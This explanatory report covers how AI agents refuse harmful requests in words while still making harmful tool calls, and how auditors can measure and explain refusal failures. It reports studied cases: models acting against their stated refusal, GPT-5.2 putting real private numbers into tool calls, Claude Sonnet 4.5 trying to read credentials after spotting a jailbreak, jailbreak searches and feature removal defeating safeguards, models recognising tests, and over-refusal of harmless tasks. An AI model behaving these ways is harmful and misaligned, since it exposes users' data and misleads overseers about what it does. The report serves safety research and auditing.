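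*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how often seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, refused a request in words but called a tool for it in the same turn. Each model had one tool, which fetched a web page. The researchers paired 296 harmful requests with real pages on the same subjects and asked the models to use the pages to help. Of the calls the models made, 33.6% came with a refusal, counting only refusals that objected to the request and not statements that the model was unable to help. The share ranged from zero in Mistral 7B, which made only 23 calls, to 47% in Mistral Nemo.

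The models often used the pages they fetched; fetching alone would have done no harm. Mistral Nemo refused in writing in 47% of its calls and gave a harmful response after 87%. Because these add up to 134%, at least 34% of its calls involved both.

A model that didn't call the tool wasn't necessarily safe either. Mistral 7B called it for only 8% of the harmful requests, but when it made no call, it gave a harmful answer from memory about 65% of the time. Judged by its calls alone, it would look like the safest of the seven models, but it gave harmful responses to 67% of the requests overall, a higher rate than four of the other six.

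Commercial models also refuse in words after acting. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, and all six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused in their final message. With a system prompt that stressed safety, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of runs. In some of these cases, the model may have switched to refusing because of what the tools returned, since it writes the final message after seeing those results. Other cases are harder to explain that way, such as those in which GPT-5.2 masked private details like Social Security numbers in its text but put the real values in its tool calls.

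### Two questions about one turn

When a reply declines and then supplies the harmful content, "Why did it refuse rather than answer?" has no correct answer. With tools we can divide the question in two, because the text and the call are separate outputs, each with its own alternative. Each has its own margin:

- *m*<sub>text</sub> = score for declining in words − score for answering in words
- *m*<sub>call</sub> = score for making no call − score for making the call

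The model declines in words if *m*<sub>text</sub> is positive and acts if *m*<sub>call</sub> is negative, so it can do both in the same turn. "Why did it refuse?" and "Why did it act?" can then both have true answers. Swapping fact and foil reverses the sign of an explanation only within one margin, so reversing the sign of an explanation of the refusal doesn't explain the action.

The two margins may still depend on the same thing. Suppose both use one harm signal, *h*, but a call needs a stronger signal to stop it:

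- *m*<sub>text</sub> = *h* − 1
- *m*<sub>call</sub> = *h* − 4

If *h* is 3, the margins are 2 and −1, so the model refuses in words but still makes the call. Raising *h* to 5 would also stop the call. But if *m*<sub>call</sub> depended only on how strongly the prompt asked for action, a stronger harm signal would make the verbal refusal firmer without changing the call.

A case from Cartagena and Teixeira suggests that some reasons for acting apply only to tool calls. In its written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a jailbreak and decided not to play along, but then tried to read four secret credentials. It reasoned that the tools' own access controls would determine whether the user had permission, and in this run they did block the calls. If we take that reasoning at face value, the model decided not to play along because it recognised the jailbreak, but still made the calls because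 it trusted the access controls.

None of these researchers traced a turn where the model's words contradicted its actions through the model's activations. The evidence for separate routes to text and action comes from experiments that change an internal signal and count the model's tool calls.

### How far the refusal signal controls the call

Gupta and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each model from the chat versions of their requests. When the models had tools, activation along this direction fell in four of the five, and in all five a lower activation made an unsafe call more likely. They then restored the activation to its chat level. If the weaker activation explained the unsafe calls, this should have stopped most of them.

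| Model | Unsafe calls stopped | Stopped because the model made no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 24% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 87% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 29% |

Four of the models still made most of their unsafe tool calls after the signal was restored. Where restoring it worked, it usually stopped the model from using a tool at all, and 80% to 96% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The direction seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

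Gemma may not be an exception, because there were only about 40 unsafe calls to stop and its direction may not represent refusal. Removing the direction mostly produced broken text. Removing an adjusted version made Gemma refuse every harmful chat request, although removing a refusal direction should reduce refusals. In Qwen, removal also increased refusals, from 78% to 94%. If the direction doesn't reliably control refusal in chat, its failure to control calls is weaker evidence that refusals in text and in calls depend on separate mechanisms.

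Nawal and colleagues also steered the models with a direction they had calculated from written refusals without the tool. Compared with steering in a random direction, this reduced calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes 3 (a model based on Llama) and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but increased them by 12 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The results for the other three models were inconclusive. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model, so we can't compare the sizes of the effects between models. But the increase in Qwen is hard to reconcile with a single refusal signal that controls text and calls in the same way in every model.

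The models withheld calls partly because of what the user wanted to do, even if the process that writes refusals is not the cause. They fetched the same pages 95% to 100% of the time when the user only wanted a summary. When Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful action in a request with a neutral one, such as describing the subject, calls rose by 19 points on average, compared with only 8 when they replaced the harmful topic.

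### Tools in view

A model may become less likely to refuse before anyone asks it to use a tool. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests and changed the setting in steps. A system prompt describing the model as an autonomous agent made little difference on its own. The table shows the results of making tools visible but telling the model to answer in prose, and of telling it to use the tools.

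| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 79% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 64% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 89% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Every model refused less often when tools were visible, and less often still when the instructions called for action. The refusal rate fell by 16 to 84 percentage points in total, and the visible tools accounted for 23% to 62% of that drop. Between chat and action, the models' activations moved along a refusal direction, and most of that movement occurred when the tools became visible.

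The models still registered harm when tools were present, and a harm direction from chat still separated harmful requests from harmless ones well. But at similar levels of this harm signal, the models refused less often with tools. The difference was largest among the third of requests with the weakest signal, where the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. This fits the example in which text and calls share a harm signal but stopping a call takes a stronger signal. It also fits the missing-link explanation of harmful compliance, in which a model registers harm but doesn't form a refusal.

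However, the harm signal differed somewhat between chat and tool use. The harm directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71. In seven models, Rodríguez and colleagues also identified the neurons that contributed more to the signal in one setting than in the other, and silencing them weakened the signal most in the setting where they contributed more. An automated search for jailbreak text overcame refusals with tools more often than chat refusals in all seven models tested.

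Refusals may also have dropped because the requests ask the model to carry out a task, which it can do with tools but not in chat. Without tools, Gemma 4 12B also declined about 82% of harmless requests, usually citing the lack of tools, and Llama 3.1 8B declined about 39%. On harmful requests, no more than about 5% of any model's chat replies cited only a lack of tools, so the lack of tools can't explain most of the refusals that gave a reason. But Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest drop, refused without giving a reason in 65% of its chat replies, and having tools may have removed some of those refusals.

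### A format with no place for a refusal

A tool call has fields for a function and its settings but none for an objection, so the format may make refusal less likely. Epifantsev and colleagues found that an instruction to reply with a single letter has a similar effect on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct letter about as often for questions it usually refused when they were open-ended as for the rest, so it had the knowledge to answer both groups.

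The researchers estimated at each layer which token the model was likely to write first. On open questions that Llama often refused, the probability of a token that begins a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25 of 32. On multiple-choice questions, the correct letter became likely between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of a token that begins a refusal stayed close to zero at every layer.

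The model could still have refused under the single-letter format, since it could begin its reply with any token, but a refusal would have broken the instruction. If that were the only obstacle, we might expect Llama to form a strong refusal signal anyway. The signal was about as weak as for harmless prompts, so the format seems to have kept most of it from forming, as well as ruling out a refusal in the reply. Qwen3 8B provides much weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

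If the format is part of the problem, giving the model a way to refuse within it should help. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) gave agents an optional safety check before each action and a refusal tool, which a model calls like any other tool and which ends the task. Without further training, these changes cut GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour from 0.31 to 0.07 and GPT-5's from 0.11 to 0.06. GPT-4o also refused 19% of harmless tasks, and GPT-5 refused 24%. The safety check may account for some of the benefit, because the researchers added both changes together.

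### Whether more training closes the gap

Another explanation is that developers have trained models to refuse in chat but not to refuse to act. Most of the safety training data for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and Anthropic said in May 2026 that it believes gaps in this training were largely responsible for harmful behaviour in tests where the models acted as agents.

Training on tool use can help, but the results vary. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several methods, including one that trains agents to refuse harmful tasks and also trains them on harmless tasks that use tools. When Agarwal and colleagues trained small models to use their refusal tool, the harm score fell from 0.18 to 0.09 in Qwen 2.5 7B but rose from 0.06 to 0.09 in Microsoft's Phi-4. Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless tasks before training and 19% afterwards, so the training may have made it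 less cautious in general.

Training on text alone better tests whether refusing in words and refusing to act share a mechanism. If they don't, teaching a model to refuse in words should leave its tool calls unchanged. Nawal and colleagues trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call.

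Harmful tool calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, while all three still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. The other four results are hard to interpret because the training disrupted ordinary tool use. For example, two models stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. The researchers trained each model only once, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

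Anthropic has found a similar transfer. If a model first went through an extra stage called model spec midtraining, later training on simple conversations without tools could improve its behaviour as an agent.

These results are evidence against fully separate mechanisms for refusing in text and withholding tool calls, at least in the models where the training transferred. But they don't show that a single mechanism controls both. In the main test, Llama, Hermes and Mistral Nemo called the tool for 70%, 85% and 90% of harmful requests, so even drops of this size would leave many harmful calls. A partly shared mechanism fits the results better, because training on text could reduce harmful calls without eliminating them.

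A gap in training can't by itself explain why the same model refuses a request in chat but acts on it with tools, just as o3's training couldn't explain why it answered only one of two wordings. The gap may be why the model responds differently when it has tools, but Rodríguez and colleagues could not determine which stage of training was responsible.

Researchers could investigate this by repeating those measurements before and after training a model to refuse harmful actions. If the model then refused at similar levels of harm in both settings, using mostly the same neurons, training would probably have extended its existing refusal mechanism to actions. If it stopped making harmful calls but the neurons still differed, it would more likely have learned a separate way to refuse.

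## What the asymmetry means for auditing safety behaviour

An auditor of safety behaviour checks whether a model refuses the requests its developer says it refuses. One harmful answer refutes the claim that a model refuses a certain kind of request, but no number of refusals can prove it, because the model might answer the next request. This is true however the model works internally. Refusals can still show that failures are probably rare.

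### What 300 refusals can show

Suppose a model fails to refuse a proportion *p* of requests. The chance that it refuses every one of *n* independent tests is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>

If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, the chance is about 4.9%. An auditor who sees 300 refusals and no failures can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three:

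upper limit on *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

A failure rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need 30,000 tests without a failure.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that the auditor drew them at random from the requests the model will receive. Neither is true when people search for failures. They reword a request that nearly produced a failure, so each test depends on the last. If the 300 tests are ten rewordings of each of 30 requests, and the model always treats all ten alike, the auditor has only 30 independent tests and the upper limit is about 10%.

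A search is still the quickest way to refute a claim that a model always refuses. But a tester who finds 20 harmful answers in 300 attempts has not measured a failure rate of 7%, because ordinary users don't choose their requests that way. An auditor needs a random sample to estimate the rate and a search to find failures the sample missed, and should report the two counts separately.

Even a good estimate for ordinary users may not apply to someone determined to get an answer. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

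### Why explaining a refusal doesn't predict a failure

Explaining why a model refused one request doesn't get around these limits, because the explanation describes steps that worked and doesn't identify the requests for which one of those steps would fail.

To predict failures, the auditor would have to know which other requests produce a harm signal too weak to trigger a refusal. Those might include the same request in another language or as a multiple-choice question. An explanation of a harmful answer is more useful for this than an explanation of a refusal. It identifies a step that failed, which suggests what to test next, but it doesn't show how often that step fails.

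What the auditor should test also depends on how refusal works:

| View | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|
| One switch controls both outcomes | How close different kinds of request come to the threshold for refusing |
| The model answers unless something triggers a refusal | Which kinds of harm have no trigger |
| Harmful answering has its own mechanism | How useful the model's harmful answers are when it can't refuse |
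| The asymmetry lies in the question | Whether the explanations of refusals and answers use the same foil |

A test of a model's refusals and a test of how much harm it can do may give different results. A model that stops refusing under attack but then writes only vague or broken text fails the first test and may pass the second.

### A procedure applied to one case

Suppose a housing association offers its tenants a chat assistant that runs on an open model. The assistant has a tool for looking up tenancy records, and a separate filter checks each reply before the user sees it. The assistant must not tell anyone where another tenant lives. The auditor has the logs and the model's weights. The figures in this example are invented.

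The auditor begins with a random sample of 300 past requests for another tenant's address, replaces the real names with those of invented tenants, and runs the requests again.

| What happened | Requests | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave the address and the filter let it through | 6 | The address |
| The model gave the address and the filter blocked the reply | 25 | A refusal |
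| The model declined in words but looked up the record | 12 | A refusal |
| The model declined and did not look up the record | 257 | A refusal |

Someone who read only the replies would count 6 failures, or 2%, with a margin of error from about 0.7% to 4.3%. But the model itself wrote the address 31 times, or 10% of the time, so the filter prevented most of the harm. The model's higher failure rate would matter if the association changed its filter, or if another organisation used the same model without one.

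The auditor scores text and actions separately because a model can refuse in words while using a tool. In this example the model looked up the record 43 times, giving the address 31 times and refusing the other 12. The lookups that came with a refusal revealed nothing to the user, but if the tool had sent messages or changed records, the model would have acted despite refusing.

The auditor has to state the foil, meaning the outcome or case used for comparison, before looking for causes. If the question is why the user got the address rather than a refusal, there are two answers in each of the six cases, because either the model or the filter could have stopped the address from reaching the user. The question of why the model wrote this address but declined to write another concerns only the model.

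For this second question, the auditor needs a sample with all four outcomes, including harmless requests such as a tenant asking for the address on their own tenancy. To get 50 requests for each outcome, the auditor has to search for 19 more harmful answers. Searching for them is acceptable because this sample is for finding causes, not estimating rates. Joad and colleagues point out that an unmodified model scores 50% by construction on a test set balanced this way. The harmless requests also help the auditor catch a bad fix, since a model that refused everything would look perfect on harmful requests alone.

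Suppose the model gave most of its harmful answers after the user mentioned a repair. Those requests might also be longer or more polite than the ones it refused, so the auditor writes matched pairs of requests that name the same tenant in almost the same words, with only one mentioning a repair. If the model refuses one and answers the other, the mention of a repair caused the difference.

The auditor can then investigate what changed inside the model. If the harm signal is weaker in the answered requests, the auditor can raise it to its level in the matching refusals and, as a reverse test, lower it in the refused requests. In both tests, the auditor reads the full reply, not only its first word.

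| Raising the signal restores refusal | Lowering the signal removes refusal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The weaker signal accounts for the difference |
| Yes | No | The repair wording also changed something else that helped to prevent refusal |
| No | Yes | Refusal needs this signal and at least one other |
| No | No | The cause is elsewhere, or the auditor changed the wrong layer |

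The auditor should repeat both tests with random changes of the same size, and on harmless requests. If raising the signal also makes the model refuse to tell tenants their own addresses, the signal may push the model towards refusing in general. An auditor who wants to explain refusals about privacy should also include requests about privacy when calculating the signal. Joad and colleagues suppressed refusals much more broadly by removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal than by removing one calculated from safety refusals alone.

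If the developer then retrains the model, the auditor needs a fresh random sample, because the model may have learned the old examples. If there are no failures in 300 new tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is again about 1%.

### Five measures to report

Liu and colleagues recommend that audits of refusal report five measures together. The measures suit questions with two possible answers, so the auditor of the housing assistant could invent tenants who each live on one of two streets.

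| Measure | What it would test in the housing case |
|---|---|
| Probe recovery | Whether a probe can read the correct street from the activations when the model refuses |
| Answer release | Whether copying one token's activations from an answered request makes the model name the street |
| Answer suppression | Whether the reverse copy stops the correct street from scoring higher than the wrong one |
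| Full refusal | Whether the model then writes a refusal |
| Gap between directions | How much more often the correct street scores higher after the first copy than after the reverse copy |

The measures are worth separating because a result on one may not hold for another. For example, stopping an answer doesn't always produce a refusal. The gap is the least useful of the five on its own because it depends partly on how often the correct street scores higher before any copying. The auditor should report that frequency too.

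Probe recovery has a limit that resembles the one on testing for refusals. Liu and colleagues measure it in bits:

information recovered = *H* − average of −log<sub>2</sub>(*q*)

*H* is the uncertainty about the answer, which is 1 bit for two equally likely streets. *q* is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct street. If *q* is always 0.8, the probe recovers about 0.68 bits. This is a minimum, since a more powerful probe might recover more. A failed probe therefore can't show that the information is absent.

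### Whether probes overestimate control

Liu and colleagues also warn against audits that use only probes, and they describe two different errors. In the abstract, they say that probe recovery can overestimate "true behavioural control". In their discussion of ethics, they say that probe-only audits can overestimate how safe a model will be when someone disturbs or steers it.

Their experiment directly supports the first warning. Probes recovered the withheld answers about as well as they recovered answers to ordinary tasks that the model performed very accurately, such as matching a verb to its subject. The probe's score therefore did not distinguish information the model used from information it withheld. An auditor who assumed that a model would reveal whatever a probe could find would overestimate the danger in ordinary use.

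The second warning applies to probes that look for a harm signal. Finding a withheld answer gives an auditor no reason to think the model is safe, but finding a harm signal could be falsely reassuring, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, as Zhao and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

A probe can still be useful in an audit of an open model. If it finds dangerous information in the model's activations when the model refuses, someone who can change those activations may be able to get the information despite the refusal. The auditor needs to intervene on the activations to test whether this is possible.

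### The case for testing behaviour alone

A company deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how often the finished service gives harmful answers. The auditor of the housing assistant could advise against a launch after seeing six addresses reach users, without measuring a harm signal. Behavioural tests also cover the model, the filter and the tools together, while an explanation of the model's activations leaves out the filter.

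Explanations from inside a model are also less certain for the systems that most people use, because most of them come from studies of small open models. Liu and colleagues developed their prompts and chose their layers on one such model, and they warn that differences in other models may partly reflect those choices. Lindsey and colleagues examined a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they worked for its developer.

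Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, makes a good argument against relying only on tests of a finished model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before release. The company argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, that many risks depend on the procedures around the model, and that a model may recognise that it is being tested. It also argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because these problems arose much earlier in development.

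An auditor could address the first two weaknesses by testing earlier and more broadly, without explaining anything inside the model. The third is a stronger reason to look inside the model, because a random sample of requests gives a misleading failure rate if the model behaves differently in tests. Written reasoning used to offer a partial check on this, but it is becoming less informative.

Behavioural tests should therefore come first in a release decision. An explanation is most useful when a developer has to repair a failure or wants to claim that a model will refuse requests unlike those in the tests. Making that claim requires more evidence than repairing a failure, because the explanation also has to hold for the untested requests.

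### When an explanation helps an attacker

The methods that identify a safeguard can also show how to disable it. Prakash and colleagues searched for features whose removal makes a model answer harmful requests, so every successful search also produced a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that better probes and interventions could extract information that a model withholds. They recommend careful evaluation and access policies for any stronger tools that work on realistic harmful requests.

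The danger depends on the kind of explanation and who can use it. Removing a feature requires the model's weights, so this method is easiest to misuse on open models, and no one can withdraw weights that people have downloaded. An explanation based on wording is riskier for commercial services, because any user could try the wording. In the housing case, the auditor could tell the developer that mentioning a repair weakens refusal, and publish only the number of failures until the developer fixes the problem.

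### Who can examine commercial models

Outsiders can apply the full procedure to an open model. For a commercial model, they usually need the developer's permission to see the activations or to run the model without its filters. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but for another organisation.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

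Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Redactions can remove most of the evidence behind an audit's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose that these redactions were made, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

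A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). He argued that a reason to keep information from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

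OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's work is the closest to the experiments on refusal, because its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to OpenAI's description (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so refusals of users' requests are not their main subject.

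Six Apollo Research staff will work at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms Mowshowitz quotes bar them from publishing what they learn in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can also ask them to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

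Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's staff will see raw chains of thought and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can say publicly whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

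Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

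No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September. For audits of refusal, a useful minimum would be to report the number of tests, how the evaluators chose them and how many harmful answers they found. Without this information, readers can't judge a claim that failures are rare, and evaluators can publish it without revealing a prompt that works or where a safeguard is.
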